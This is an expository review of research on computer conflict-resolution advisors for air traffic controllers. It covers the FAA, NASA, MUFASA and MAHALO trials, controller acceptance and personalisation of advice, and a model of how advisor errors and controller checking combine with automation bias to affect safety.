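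Having the system check the controller's own plan keeps the controller most involved in managing the traffic, and it can catch mistakes in the controller's instructions. In one case from the FAA trial, a controller cleared an aircraft to climb to 39,000 feet and, about two minutes later, cleared another to climb through that level, from 38,000 to 40,000 feet. The short-term alert came 76 seconds before the loss of separation. Every controller in the trial had menus marking which levels were predicted to be free of conflicts, so making such a check available does not ensure that the controller will use it in time or act on it.

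AWARE has two modes. In advisory mode, the controller receives the proposal and does everything else. In execution mode, the assistant announces the manoeuvre, initially 30 seconds ahead, and then carries it out. Pérez-Castán and colleagues write that the assistant acts on its own after this notice, but also that the controller has to accept or reject the manoeuvre first. Execution mode is at level 5 of the ten-level automation scale if the assistant needs an explicit yes, and at level 6 if silence counts as consent. At level 6, a controller busy with another aircraft approves the manoeuvre without having looked at it. The controller remains responsible in both cases.

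The nine controllers interviewed, from several air traffic services, strongly preferred advisory mode. Many wanted several options when traffic was light or moderate, along with a way to try out a manoeuvre before issuing it. In heavy traffic, some would accept one clear proposal if they trusted the system. They saw automatic execution mainly as a last safety net for when the controller no longer had time to work out a solution.

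This last preference conflicts with the idea of a veto. If the system acts only when the controller has run out of time, the controller has no time to check the manoeuvre either, and 30 seconds of notice is not enough for supervision. Such a function would need the same evidence of safety as a system acting alone. The controllers interviewed were also judging an early prototype that could not propose headings or speed changes. They said they often use those first, so their views might change with a better tool.

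### The FAA trial: ranked options

MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that works for the FAA, has been developing computed resolutions since the 1980s. In 1998 it added them to the prototype of the User Request Evaluation Tool, but the version that reached the FAA's en-route centres did not include them. The trial by Hah and colleagues tested a later MITRE design, Conflict Resolution Advisories. Its menus ranked possible turns, levels and speeds and marked the best.

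Twelve working controllers took part. The experiment used two high-altitude Kansas City sectors, so the researchers chose controllers from other centres to make them all equally unfamiliar with the airspace. In each sector, a radar controller spoke to the aircraft while an associate planned ahead and coordinated with other sectors. The researchers compared runs in which neither controller had advisories, only the associate had them, or both did. Each run lasted 50 minutes, with traffic rising from a third of the sector's normal alert level to one and a half times that level.

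Even in the condition without advisories, controllers had a conflict probe, trial planning and menus that coloured each level, heading and speed according to whether it was clear. The trial therefore measured any benefit that ranked proposals added to tools for checking the controllers' own plans.

Controllers acted earlier with advisories. The researchers had identified 26 pairs of aircraft that could lose separation if the controllers did not intervene. Without advisories, 62% of these pairs triggered a warning that they would pass within 6 miles in less than 6 minutes. That fell to 24% when the associate had advisories and 23% when both controllers did. For the 22 pairs that needed action in any case, the last instruction came on average 6.4 minutes before the expected loss of separation without advisories, 9.0 minutes before when the associate had them, and 8.5 minutes before when both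 controllers did. In the head-on example, acting at 9 minutes instead of 6.4 cuts the required turn from 5.6 degrees to 4.

Other results were weaker. Controllers' workload ratings did not differ between the conditions, and neither did aircraft flight time or distance. According to the report's executive summary, there were fewer short-term alerts when advisories were available, but the difference was too small to rule out chance. Controllers caused eight losses of separation: four without advisories, three when the associate had them and one when both controllers did. These numbers are too small to show an improvement.

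The trial also does not show whether controllers acted earlier because they followed the advice. Hah and colleagues counted how often controllers opened the menus but had not yet analysed what they did with the proposals. Associates opened them about 33 times per run with advisories and 21 times without, and spent 5.4 seconds on each opening instead of 4.0. Most of these openings were for aircraft with no conflict warning. Controllers may have been using the menus to plan ordinary clearances, which would still be valuable but is different from accepting a computer's solution.

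Controllers rated the advisories as useful overall, and seven of the twelve wanted them at both positions. They complained of too much information, too many clicks and manoeuvres that went against normal practice, such as turning one aircraft in front of another. Some found the tool less useful when they were very busy. All said they had received too little training, and their workload ratings fell over the test days, so experienced users may do better than those in the trial. But every run used the same traffic with new call signs, so controllers could have learned where conflicts would arise, even though the researchers varied the order of the conditions to limit this effect.

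### The NASA trial: advice on request

In August 2012 NASA tested a conflict resolver that ran only when the controller requested it. *Analysis of Interactive Conflict Resolution Tool Usage in a Mixed Equipage Environment*, by Homola, Morey and colleagues, analyses the part of the experiment with traffic about 50% above then-current levels. Controllers could reach half of the aircraft by datalink and the rest only by voice.

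Five radar controllers each worked one high-altitude sector, based on the airspace around Cleveland, in six 40-minute runs. Two more participants acted as area supervisors. Six of the seven were current front-line managers at en-route centres, and the other had recently retired from that job. Retired controllers assisted them and handled the surrounding airspace. The tool could search for a solution for the aircraft the controller selected, or for either aircraft if the controller had no preference. The controller could then accept, change or reject the result.

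The system showed controllers 1,073 conflicts, counting a conflict twice if it appeared in two sectors. Controllers used the resolver for 22% of these, most often when eight to nine minutes remained. They called it 354 times, and in 20% of those calls it found no solution. Of the 258 proposals analysed, controllers accepted 118 (46%) and rejected the other 140.

Controllers rejected 74% of proposals for aircraft they had to call by voice, compared with 47% for aircraft with a datalink. A voice clearance required a radio call and then a computer entry, whereas controllers could send a datalink clearance directly. They also rejected 75% of proposals for aircraft under another controller's responsibility, compared with 51% for their own, and 67% when the loss of separation would happen outside their sector, compared with 45% inside it. Controllers can therefore reject a safe manoeuvre because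 issuing it takes more work than they think it deserves.

After rejecting a proposal, controllers most often asked for a solution for the other aircraft in the pair. The next most common responses were to issue a different kind of manoeuvre, such as a level change instead of a turn, and to hand the aircraft on with the conflict unresolved. Controllers kept requesting the tool's solutions at a steady rate throughout the six runs and rated their confidence in them at 5.5 out of 7.

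Homola and colleagues suggest that controllers sometimes used the resolver to explore the traffic rather than to get a finished answer. The repeated requests fit this explanation, but the researchers inferred it from recordings of what controllers did, not from reasons the controllers gave at the time. With only five radar controllers, personal habits also strongly affect the results. One controller used the resolver for 34% of the conflicts in their sector and another for only 6%. Separate experiments are needed to show how explanations and personal style affect acceptance.

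The results do not show whether the resolver made the traffic safer, because the analysis has no matching runs without it. Controllers lost separation 15 times, or about once every 80 minutes in each sector. The resolver played some part in two of these cases but did not cause either. In one, the conflict warning came less than a minute before the loss, too late for a tool designed to work at least three minutes ahead. In the other, a controller in a neighbouring sector asked for a solution three times and the resolver found none.

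In both trials, controllers typically dealt with conflicts or asked for help eight or nine minutes ahead, when two head-on airliners are still about 140 miles apart. The 2023 policy's reward covers aircraft within about half a nautical mile of each other. Making its output readable would not be enough, because controllers need advice much earlier than such a policy has learned to give it.

### When the controller follows only some of the advice

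The resolvers in the AWARE, FAA and NASA studies propose a manoeuvre for one aircraft at a time. Brittain and colleagues instead trained a single policy that every aircraft uses, so the manoeuvres it learns depend on the other aircraft following it too. This can make manoeuvres smaller and more efficient, but only if every aircraft makes its share of them.

The two head-on airliners in the earlier example have 3.6 minutes left before they meet. If each turns right by 5 degrees, they pass 5 miles apart. If the controller accepts the first turn but rejects the second, they pass only 2.5 miles apart, so neither turn is enough without the other. If the controller instead turns the second aircraft left by 5 degrees, both drift towards the same side and remain on a collision course.

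Delay can have a similar effect, because the controller calls one pilot at a time. By the time the second aircraft receives its instruction, the first may have been turning for half a minute. The policy bases its choices on the current positions of the traffic, so by then it would choose a different instruction for the second aircraft.

Another problem is that the policy's inputs include the previous action of each aircraft and of its neighbours. In training, each aircraft takes the action that the policy chooses, but a controller may reject that action. If the advisor records a rejected climb as the aircraft's previous action, the policy's next proposal would be based on a climb that never happened. The advisor has to use the clearances that controllers issue and the movements that the radar shows, and even then it may face combinations of inputs that never occurred in training.

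The New York results suggested that the 2023 policy works best when nearly all aircraft follow it, but NASA's controllers accepted only 46% of proposals. Controllers who reject a proposal usually handle the conflict another way, but conditions in a controlled sector would still be very different from those in which a policy was trained on complete cooperation.

One remedy is to train the advisor in a simulator where controllers sometimes reject, change or delay its advice. The simulator would have to reject some kinds of advice much more often than others, rather than at random, because NASA's controllers did. For example, they turned down about three-quarters of proposals for aircraft they reached by voice. The simulator would also have to model what controllers do instead.

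Another option is to show linked manoeuvres as one advisory, so that the controller can see that the second turn depends on the first. The controller then has more to check and two pilots to call. A simpler rule would be to show only manoeuvres that resolve the conflict even if every other aircraft continues as already cleared. The AWARE tool tests its proposals in this way. In the head-on example, the rule would replace two 5-degree turns with one of 10 degrees. One aircraft would fly a longer detour, but the controller would have only one clearance to judge and one pilot to call.

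## Why controllers accept or reject advice

Controllers in the NASA trial rejected more than half of the resolver's proposals, most often when issuing the clearance took extra work. European researchers have studied whether controllers also reject advice because they would have solved the conflict differently or because they can't see why the system proposes a particular manoeuvre. Machine learning offers a new way to address the first of these reasons, because developers can train an advisor on a controller's own solutions.

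### Familiar advice and explained advice

Strategic conformance is how closely a system's way of solving a problem matches the individual controller's. Westin's doctoral thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Strategic Conformance* (2017), links the failure of earlier resolution tools partly to such a mismatch. Those tools calculated an optimum, such as the shortest route, whereas controllers rely on rules of thumb, such as putting two aircraft on diverging paths. Controllers already know what a familiar manoeuvre is for, while an unfamiliar one takes more effort to check and is easier to reject.

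Transparency is how much of the basis for its advice the system shows to the controller. Researchers expected it to help most with unfamiliar advice, because a controller who can see the reason for an odd manoeuvre may come to accept it. Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023), in *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, give a name to each combination of the two properties:

| | Controller cannot see the reason | Controller can see the reason |
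|---|---|---|
| Manoeuvre unlike the controller's own | "Stupid AI" | "Peculiar AI" |
| Manoeuvre like the controller's own | "Confusing AI" | "Perfect AI" |

They describe a system in the bottom row as "doing the right thing" and one in the top row as "doing a strange thing". These descriptions assume that the controller's own solution is right, and they leave out advice that is familiar but wrong.

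### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

To study conformance, researchers need advice that matches what a particular controller would do, and no algorithm could guarantee that. The European project MUFASA therefore recorded controllers' solutions and replayed them as machine advice.

Sixteen participants from the Shannon control centre in Ireland first handled traffic exercises by hand. Twelve were active en-route controllers, three were trainees close to qualifying and one worked in a tower. Each exercise lasted two minutes, ran at four times normal speed and contained one planned conflict between two aircraft. All the traffic flew at the same level, so the participants could keep aircraft apart only by changing their headings and speeds.

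The researchers then spent two weeks turning the recordings into advisories. They rotated the exercises and renamed the entry and exit points so that the same traffic looked new. When the controllers came back, a "conflict" window offered them a manoeuvre, with buttons to accept or reject it. The manoeuvre was the controller's own earlier solution in half the cases and a colleague's different but workable one in the rest. Afterwards the controllers said they had not recognised their own solutions.

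Westin reports that they accepted 337 of 512 advisories. The results varied with the source of the advice and also with how busy the traffic was:

| | Accepted | Average time to respond |
|---|---|---|
| Controller's own earlier solution | 75.0% | 4.9 seconds |
| Colleague's solution | 56.6% | 5.9 seconds |
| Busy traffic | 74.6% | 5.1 seconds |
| Light traffic | 57.0% | 5.7 seconds |

Conformance raised acceptance by 18 percentage points, a large effect for a change that made the advice no safer, since both kinds of solution resolved the conflict. The one-second saving matters less, because one controller in the FAA trial needed 32 seconds to handle an advisory.

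Busy traffic raised acceptance by almost as much as conformance did. Westin suggests that controllers under time pressure may not have evaluated the advice fully. If so, a high acceptance rate alone does not show whether the advice was a good match or was checked in a hurry.

The researchers also varied whether the system dropped an advisory or carried it out when a controller did not answer within 15 seconds. They found no difference between the two modes, but controllers seldom let the time run out, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effects of treating silence as consent.

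Controllers rejected a quarter (64 of 256) of the advisories that repeated their own solutions. Westin suggested that this may be because controllers solve the same conflict differently from one day to the next, or because they resist advice from any source.

### Three explanations for the rejections

In *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* (2015), Westin, Borst and Hilburn tested whether inconsistency, a bias against machines and the design of the display affect acceptance of automation. They used the replay method again, with five experienced Swedish controllers and nine trainees, and tested one conflict between two aircraft crossing at a right angle.

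All 14 participants solved this conflict four times by hand. They were more consistent in their general approach than in the details. In at least three of the four attempts, seven participants sent the aircraft they were controlling behind the other, and four sent it in front. But only three consistently turned the same aircraft to the right. Some turned both aircraft a little, which a single-aircraft advisory cannot reproduce.

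This makes inconsistency the best supported of the three explanations. A controller may habitually pass one aircraft behind the other but vary which aircraft they turn. An exact replay of a past solution also copies details that were never part of the habit, so it may look wrong to the same controller a few weeks later. But the evidence is indirect, because the follow-up did not examine the 64 rejections.

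To test for bias, the researchers told the experienced controllers that some advisories came from another controller and some from automation, though the solutions were the same. The controllers rejected only one advisory out of 20, so there were almost no rejections to compare between the two sources. In a questionnaire, they rated the supposedly human solutions as slightly safer and more like their own. Two participants also agreed that they had accepted advisories they disagreed with.

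The nine trainees tested two versions of the display, both using a solution space diagram, a ring around the selected aircraft that marks which headings lead to a conflict. The simpler version covered only the aircraft's present speed. The fuller one covered all its possible speeds, so each neighbouring aircraft appeared as a triangular no-go area. The trainees said the fuller display made the reasons for a solution much easier to understand, but they accepted advice equally often with both.

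Trainees accepted 14 of the 18 advisories that matched their style (77.8%) and 12 of the 18 that did not (66.7%). Westin and colleagues describe this as replicating the MUFASA result, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### MAHALO: learned advice in two field studies

MUFASA's advice did not come from a learning system. Its successor, MAHALO, set out to build one and to vary conformance and transparency together. Westin, Borst and colleagues report the results in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*.

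Thirty-four controllers took part, 18 in Italy and 16 in Sweden. MAHALO's *SIM2B data collection completed* (2022) confirms the Swedish number. Two controllers had faulty data, so the analysis covers 32. Cocchioni and colleagues give the total as 35 in one place and 36 in another. The figure of 36 probably counts everyone who attended the first session, because the training set has 1,296 solutions, the number 36 controllers would produce by solving 36 conflicts each.

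In that first session, controllers worked by hand through six exercises, six times each. The researchers then prepared three kinds of advice:

- **Group-average advice** came from a neural network trained on the solutions of all the controllers. It read a small image of the solution space diagram and chose one of 16 ranges of heading change, such as 11 to 15 degrees to the right.
- **Personal advice** was meant to come from the same kind of network, trained on one controller. Thirty-six solutions per person were too few for stable learning, so the researchers looked for patterns in each controller's repeated solutions and wrote the advice from those.
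- **Optimised advice** ignored the controllers' habits. It used an older method in which aircraft repel one another like electric charges while their destinations attract them. A reinforcement learning program adjusted how early this method acted and how far apart it aimed to keep the aircraft.

In MAHALO, the least conforming advice relied on reinforcement learning, and the most conforming advice did not come from a trained model. The project therefore tested how controllers respond to personalised advice, but not whether a machine can learn to give it.

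The same controllers returned four to six weeks later to supervise an automated agent that handled routine traffic and proposed a turn for each conflict. They saw each kind of advice at three levels of transparency: a line showing the new heading, the line with the solution space diagram, or both plus a written explanation. The explanation included the miss distance, meaning how far apart the aircraft would be at their closest. Each controller completed 18 runs, covering every combination of advice and transparency with two conflicts. They could accept a turn, alter it or choose a level change instead, and in Sweden they could also reject it outright.

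Agreement with the advice, on a scale from 0 to 100, did not follow one pattern:

| | Aircraft crossing at 68 degrees | Aircraft crossing at 134 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | Highest for optimised advice | No overall difference |
| Sweden | Personal and optimised advice above group-average | Personal and group-average advice above optimised |

Personal advice did better than optimised advice in one of the four cases and worse in another. In the first Italian case, controllers even rated the optimised turn as more like their own solution than the supposedly personal one. The researchers had defined each personal style from six examples per conflict, but most controllers varied the aircraft, the direction or the miss distance across those examples. The "personal" advice therefore often didn't match the controller's style, so the mixed results are weak evidence against conformance itself.

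"Optimised" also meant different things in the two countries. In Italy, the advice came early, with a turn of about 15 degrees and a miss distance of roughly 7 nautical miles. In Sweden, it came later than most controllers would have acted, and the intended miss distance was more than 10 nautical miles. These differences mean the Swedish study is not a straightforward repeat of the Italian one.

### The distance a controller likes to keep

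Westin and colleagues found a clearer pattern in miss distance. They split the controllers at each site into halves by how close their usual miss distance was to the one in the optimised advice. For the 134-degree conflict in Italy, with the written explanation, the half with similar preferences typically left the distance unchanged, while the other half altered it by a median of 2.6 miles. In the equivalent Swedish case, the changes were 1.1 miles for the half with similar preferences and 3.2 miles for the other half.

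This is plausible, and it fits the margins that controllers interviewed for AWARE preferred, which total 7 to 10 miles. The Italian advice was at the lower end of that range and the Swedish advice was just above the upper end, so each would suit some controllers and not others.

The statistical evidence for this pattern is weaker than it appears. Seven measures, three levels of transparency and four combinations of country and conflict make 84 comparisons between the halves, with seven or nine people in each half. Eleven comparisons reached the usual 5% significance threshold, and chance would produce about four. In one of the eleven, the controllers with less similar preferences agreed more with the advice. The result is a good reason to test miss distance directly by letting each controller set it, but it does not establish how much that would help.

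Such a setting would be far simpler than a learned copy of a controller's style. A controller could choose 8 miles, for example, and the advisor would search for the best manoeuvre that provides that distance. The controller would also know exactly how the system had adapted to them.

### Why explanations did not raise acceptance

Transparency had no significant main effect in MAHALO. If anything, controllers responded less favourably as the system showed them more information. The written explanation gave the intended miss distance, so controllers could easily compare it with the distance they preferred. Those who liked the distance tended to respond as favourably as before, or more so, while those who disliked it tended to change the advice.

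An explanation that reveals a disagreement is useful even if it lowers acceptance. *Modern ATM via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation*, the European Commission's CORDIS summary of the MAHALO project, illustrates this with a hypothetical system that works poorly. If its advice is explained well, controllers should accept less of it. A test of transparency should therefore measure whether it raises acceptance of good advice and lowers acceptance of bad advice. MAHALO could not run that test because it included no deliberately bad advice.

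A second European project, ARTIMATION, focused on how to present explanations. Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Management*, describe its experiment with 21 participants, about half working controllers and half students. The participants resolved conflicts for an hour in a simple simulator under three conditions. In the first, they saw only the chosen solution. In the second, a heat map showed the range of possible solutions. In the third, called "storytelling", the system presented the data behind the solution as a sequence that explained it. The researchers collected questionnaires, observations, interviews and physiological measurements.

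The professionals were less optimistic than the students that the visual explanations would improve performance. Participants thought the explanations would be more useful in planning, when there is time to study a picture, than in urgent conflicts. Like MAHALO, the experiment provides no evidence that more explanation generally makes controllers more willing to take advice. But ARTIMATION did not vary how well the advice matched each person's style, so it can't show whether explanations help with unfamiliar solutions in particular.

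In guidelines that draw on both projects, Cocchioni and colleagues say that participants rejected some valid solutions simply because they did not match their own strategy. They place the greatest benefit in the "confusing" box of the earlier table, where advice is familiar and comes with little explanation, and conclude that an effective system does not necessarily need transparency. That is reasonable if acceptance is the aim, but a controller given a familiar manoeuvre with no explanation has little except its familiarity to judge whether the system is being effective today.

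### How a system learns a controller's style

Developers can build a controller's preferences into an advisor by adding them to the reward in reinforcement learning or by training a model to predict the controller's choices.

Tran, Pham and colleagues used the reward in *An Interactive Conflict Solver for Learning Air Traffic Conflict Resolutions*. Their program showed one controller 500 conflicts, each with two aircraft on converging paths and three others nearby. The controller clicked on one aircraft's path and dragged a turning point sideways, while the display showed whether the new route was clear. The program saved the point's final position as *N*꜀.

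The learning system then proposed its own turning point, *N*, and received a penalty of the form

$$P = \lambda_1 C + \lambda_2 \lVert N - N_c \rVert$$

Here *C* is zero if the aircraft stays clear of all the others and positive if it does not, and the second term grows with the distance between the system's turning point and the controller's. Tran and colleagues set λ₁ to 1,000 and λ₂ to 1.5. A manoeuvre that fails to separate the aircraft receives a penalty of at least 1,000, while a safe one receives a penalty of about 10 for each nautical mile between the two turning points. The penalty for failing to separate the aircraft is thus at least as large as the penalty for turning 100 nautical miles from the controller's chosen point, so the system should imitate the controller only among manoeuvres that keep the aircraft separated.

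The system trained on 400 of the conflicts. In the other 100, more than 65% of its turning points were within about 10 miles of the controller's. An airliner at 480 knots takes 75 seconds to fly 10 miles, so a turn within that distance could still look late or wide to the controller. Tran and colleagues did not ask the controller to judge the results. They also assumed the controller used one consistent strategy, which the Swedish experiment makes doubtful.

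The other method is behaviour cloning, in which a model learns to predict a person's actions from recorded examples. *A Survey on Personalized Conflict Resolution Approaches in Air Traffic Control* (2025) describes how Guleria and colleagues applied it to eight experienced controllers. Their models predicted which aircraft to move, then when to begin the manoeuvre, then what heading to give, using each prediction to make the next. The models chose the same aircraft as the controller more than 92.7% of the time. Their average error was less than 5.3 nautical miles for where the manoeuvre began and less than 5.3 degrees for the heading.

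A cloned manoeuvre can look right and still lose separation, because an error of about 5 degrees matters more when the planned gap is small. In the head-on example, with four minutes left, a controller who wants a 10-mile gap turns one aircraft by 18 degrees, and a turn 5.3 degrees smaller still leaves 7 miles. If the controller had turned it by 9 degrees for a 5-mile gap, the same error would leave only 2 miles. Pure imitation has no separate term for safety, unlike the penalty used by Tran and colleagues, so the advisor has to check each prediction before showing it.

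Guleria and colleagues also showed solutions to two of the controllers and let them pick all the ones they would accept. One picked their own original solution in 97% of the conflicts and the model's prediction in 78%, but accepted a colleague's solution only if it looked identical to their own. The other, who had less radar experience, was more open to different solutions and sometimes thought them more efficient. The 97% is higher than the 75% in MUFASA, perhaps because a controller who can choose several options does not have to reject a good one when another is slightly better. These results are only suggestive because they come from two controllers.

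Data will limit either method. Guleria and colleagues recorded more than 570 conflicts to train models for two controllers, and the models predicted only heading changes. Other research finds that many controllers prefer level changes. Predicting levels and speeds as well would take many more examples, which each new controller would have to supply before receiving personal advice. The remedy suggested in the survey is to train the model on a whole group first, then adjust it with a smaller number of solutions from each person. The MAHALO results are a reason for caution, because group-average advice was the least popular kind in one of the Swedish cases.

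Most of the 16 papers in the survey deal with finding or learning controllers' strategies, and only a few measure whether controllers accept the result. The survey nevertheless concludes that personalisation is important for acceptance and that individual models do best. MUFASA supports this conclusion, but MAHALO supports it only in some cases, and the trainee experiment found a difference of two advisories. These results suggest that controllers prefer advice close to their own habits when researchers manage to identify those habits, which researchers often fail to do.

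### From acceptance to safety

An advisor can have a high acceptance rate without making traffic safer. Suppose two advisors each make 1,000 proposals, of which 20 are unsafe. Controllers accept 90% of the first advisor's proposals, safe and unsafe alike, and so let through 18 unsafe ones. With the second advisor, they accept 80% of the safe proposals and none of the unsafe ones, which makes it much safer despite its lower acceptance rate.

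The experiments on conformance can't distinguish these two cases. In MUFASA and its follow-up, the researchers truthfully told participants that every advisory would solve the conflict, so accepting one was never dangerous. It therefore made sense for the experienced Swedish controllers to accept 19 out of 20 advisories, including some they disliked. It would be unwise to expect or want the same behaviour with an advisor that can be wrong.

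Conformance may also weaken the controller's check, because a second opinion is most valuable when it does not share the first one's mistakes. Suppose a controller and an advisor each choose a bad manoeuvre in 2% of conflicts, independently of each other. Both would be wrong in one conflict in 2,500. If the advisor instead copied all the controller's mistakes, both would be wrong in one conflict in 50, and its advice would appear to confirm each mistake. Westin and colleagues concede in their follow-up study that conforming advice will sometimes reproduce human errors. A separate check for loss of separation would remove the worst of these, but not poor habits that stay within the rules.

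The unfamiliar solution may also be the better one, because an advisor can compare more routes than a controller has time to consider. That is much of the reason for having an advisor. If developers train it to propose only what the controller would have done anyway, it may save some effort but will rarely improve the decision. Tools that reinforce personal styles could also make teamwork harder. Controllers hand traffic to one another at shift changes and sector boundaries, and the controller taking over has to understand why each aircraft is on its present heading.

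Supporters of conformance reasonably reply that advice helps nobody if controllers ignore it. Rejected advice can add work, because the controller has to read the proposal, compare it with their own plan and then solve the conflict anyway. Westin and colleagues also point out that controllers may not use a system until they trust it, even though that trust may only come from using it. They propose introducing an advisor with high conformance, then gradually moving it towards better solutions as controllers come to rely on it.

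That plan might well raise acceptance, but it depends on a questionable transfer of trust. Controllers would learn to trust an advisor that agreed with them, and then receive different advice from a system with the same name and display. Their early experience would not show whether the later advice was good. Westin warns that personalised systems can influence trust independently of how well they perform. According to the survey, an advisor that keeps changing would also need repeated safety testing.

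Controllers may accept advice that only partly matches their own preferences. In a later experiment that the survey describes, Guleria and colleagues scored each possible manoeuvre on how well it matched the controller and how much time it saved, then combined the two scores with adjustable weights. Controllers liked the closest match best, a balanced solution almost as much, and the purely time-saving one less. If this result holds with more controllers, an advisor could first discard every manoeuvre that fails a safety check and then use the controller's preferences to choose among the rest.

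## What happens when the advice is wrong

An advisor in live use would sometimes be wrong, so safety would depend on how often it was wrong and how often the controller noticed. The second rate is harder to estimate, partly because it varies with the kind of error.

### Five kinds of failure

An advisor can propose an unsafe manoeuvre, such as a turn that looks wide enough only because the wind forecast is wrong. Its solution to one conflict can cause another, known as a secondary conflict, perhaps by sending an aircraft into the path of a third. It can also miss a conflict, or find a good manoeuvre too late for the controller to check it and call the pilot. In heavy traffic, it may give no advice because every manoeuvre it tries fails its own tests.

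| Failure | What the controller sees | How the controller can catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe manoeuvre | A proposal that looks like any other | Check the new path against the other traffic |
| Missed conflict | Nothing | Keep scanning aircraft that the advisor has not flagged |
| Secondary conflict | A proposal that does solve the first conflict | Look beyond the two aircraft, and further ahead |
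| Late advice | A proposal that was safe when the system calculated it | Judge whether there is still time to use it |
| Silence in heavy traffic | Nothing, or a message that there is no solution | Solve the conflict unaided at the busiest moment |

Some of these failures are common. NASA's resolver, for example, found no solution for a fifth of the controllers' requests. A missed conflict is especially hard to supervise, because the controller has no proposal to judge. To catch it, the controller has to scan the traffic as if there were no advisor, which is much of the work the advisor is meant to reduce.

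### How the two error rates combine

Let *e* be the share of advice that is unsafe and *m* the probability that the controller accepts a piece of unsafe advice. Unsafe clearances from this source then occur at the rate

$$e \cdot m$$

Suppose, for illustration, that controllers working alone give an unsafe clearance in 0.2% of conflicts, and that 0.5% of the advice is unsafe. If controllers accept 20% of the unsafe advice, the rate of unsafe clearances falls to 0.1%. If they accept 40%, it stays at 0.2%, and if they accept 60%, it rises to 0.3%. An advisor that is wrong more often than an unaided controller can therefore still improve safety if the controller catches most of its mistakes.

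This model leaves out what happens after a rejection. A controller who turns down unsafe advice still has to solve the conflict and may choose badly. More importantly, a controller may reject sound advice and replace it with a worse plan. If *u* is the unaided error rate and *r* is the share of sound advice that the controller rejects, the total becomes

$$e\,m + e\,(1-m)\,u + (1-e)\,r\,u$$

With the same values for *e* and *u*, the rate of unsafe clearances is as follows.

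| Unsafe advice accepted | No sound advice rejected | 20% of sound advice rejected | 50% of sound advice rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.10% | 0.14% | 0.20% |
| 40% | 0.20% | 0.24% | 0.30% |
| 60% | 0.30% | 0.34% | 0.40% |

Controllers who rejected advice as often as those in the NASA trial (54%) would do no better with the advisor than without it, even if they caught four out of five unsafe proposals. The calculation also doesn't account for the time spent reading a rejected proposal, which may make the controller's own plan worse.

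Averages can also mislead, because *e* and *m* probably rise together. Suppose that in light traffic 0.1% of advice is unsafe and controllers accept 10% of the unsafe advice, while in heavy traffic 0.9% is unsafe and they accept half of it. If light and heavy traffic produce equal numbers of conflicts, the averages are 0.5% and 30%. Multiplying the averages gives an unsafe rate of 0.15%, but the true rate is 0.23%, which is worse than having no advisor. This pattern is plausible because controllers in MUFASA accepted advice more often in busy traffic.

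Controllers may also scrutinize a better advisor less. If developers halve *e* to 0.25% but controllers come to accept half of the unsafe advice instead of a fifth, the rate of unsafe clearances rises from 0.1% to 0.125%. NASA's controllers each received about 13 proposals an hour, so even at the original 0.5% they would see only one unsafe proposal in about 15 hours of work. The rarer unsafe advice is, the larger an experiment has to be.

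Finally, the model treats every unsafe clearance as equally bad, although passing another aircraft at 4.8 nautical miles is much less serious than hitting it. The model also doesn't cover missed conflicts, which need separate estimates of how often the advisor misses a conflict and how often the controller then misses it too.

### Automation bias

Automation bias can mean accepting wrong advice without checking it properly, or missing a problem because the automation did not report it. Most of the evidence from air traffic control concerns missed problems. In *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) gave experienced, fully qualified controllers an aid for dealing with conflicts between aircraft. Their two experiments simulated Free Flight, a concept in which controllers mostly monitor traffic and intervene only when necessary.

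In the first experiment, a reliable aid improved the controllers' performance and reduced their mental workload. In the second, the aid was inaccurate, and the controllers were better at detecting one particular conflict without it. Metzger's doctoral thesis, *Automated decision aids in future air traffic management* (2001), which is based on three simulations with professional controllers, reports the same reversal. Metzger recorded where the controllers looked and concluded that their eye movements could explain it.

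These experiments deserve weight because the participants were professional controllers. But an effect on one conflict is weak evidence of how often controllers would miss others. Free Flight also makes the controller more passive than a separation advisor would. With an advisor, the controller still gives every clearance and so has to look at the aircraft concerned, though not necessarily at the pair that the advisor has missed.

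An older experiment in the FAA's *Office of Aerospace Medicine Technical Reports* found no such effect. Participants monitored simulated traffic with a computer aid that occasionally failed to detect a problem. The researchers expected them to be less alert and less efficient at finding these problems than people with no aid. The results did not support this, so an imperfect aid risks poorer detection but does not always cause it.

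Fewer studies have tested whether people accept wrong proposals. Trapsilawati, Wickens and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Benefits of Imperfect Conflict Resolution Advisory Aids for Future Air Traffic Control*, using an advisor whose solution to one conflict sometimes created another. Half of the 24 participants handled medium traffic and half handled heavy traffic. Each worked without an advisor, with a reliable one, and with two unreliable ones, one of which left less time before the new conflict than the other.

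Participants performed better and had less workload with the advisor than without it, even when it was unreliable, at both traffic levels. Unreliable advice lowered their trust in the advisor but did not change how much they depended on it. Asking controllers whether they trust an advisor is therefore a poor way to estimate *m*. The favourable result concerns average performance, and an experiment with 12 people in each group could miss a rare but serious failure.

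### How reliable an aid has to be

Trapsilawati and colleagues conclude that an imperfect advisor helps if its reliability is above a threshold. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (*Separation Management*, 2012) tried to find that threshold for the FAA, which was considering whether to show its conflict probe's alerts on the radar controller's display. They pooled 12 studies of imperfect automation, mostly to see how performance with an aid changed as the aid's share of correct responses rose. Aids began to help when about 65% of their responses were correct, with a 95% confidence interval from 39% to 72%.

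A learned advisor whose advice is 99.5% safe would pass this test easily, yet in the model it does harm if controllers accept 60% of its unsafe advice. Both results can be true because the pooled studies measured people's overall performance, where many small gains can outweigh a few bad mistakes. A safety case for separating airliners has to consider those mistakes separately.

The percentage also depends heavily on what the developer counts. A conflict probe is correct whenever it gives no alert for two aircraft that never come close, and a sector contains many such pairs. The FAA's probe scored above the threshold when Rein and colleagues gave it credit for all of these pairs, but below even the lower end of the interval when they gave it no credit for them. They recommend crediting a correct response only as far as it is useful to the controller. By the same reasoning, a developer should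 not raise an advisor's score by adding easy conflicts to the test.

### Losing track of the traffic

Situation awareness is a person's knowledge of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. Controllers build it partly by working out solutions, so an advisor that supplies the solutions may weaken it. The controller is then "out of the loop" and needs time to understand the traffic before intervening.

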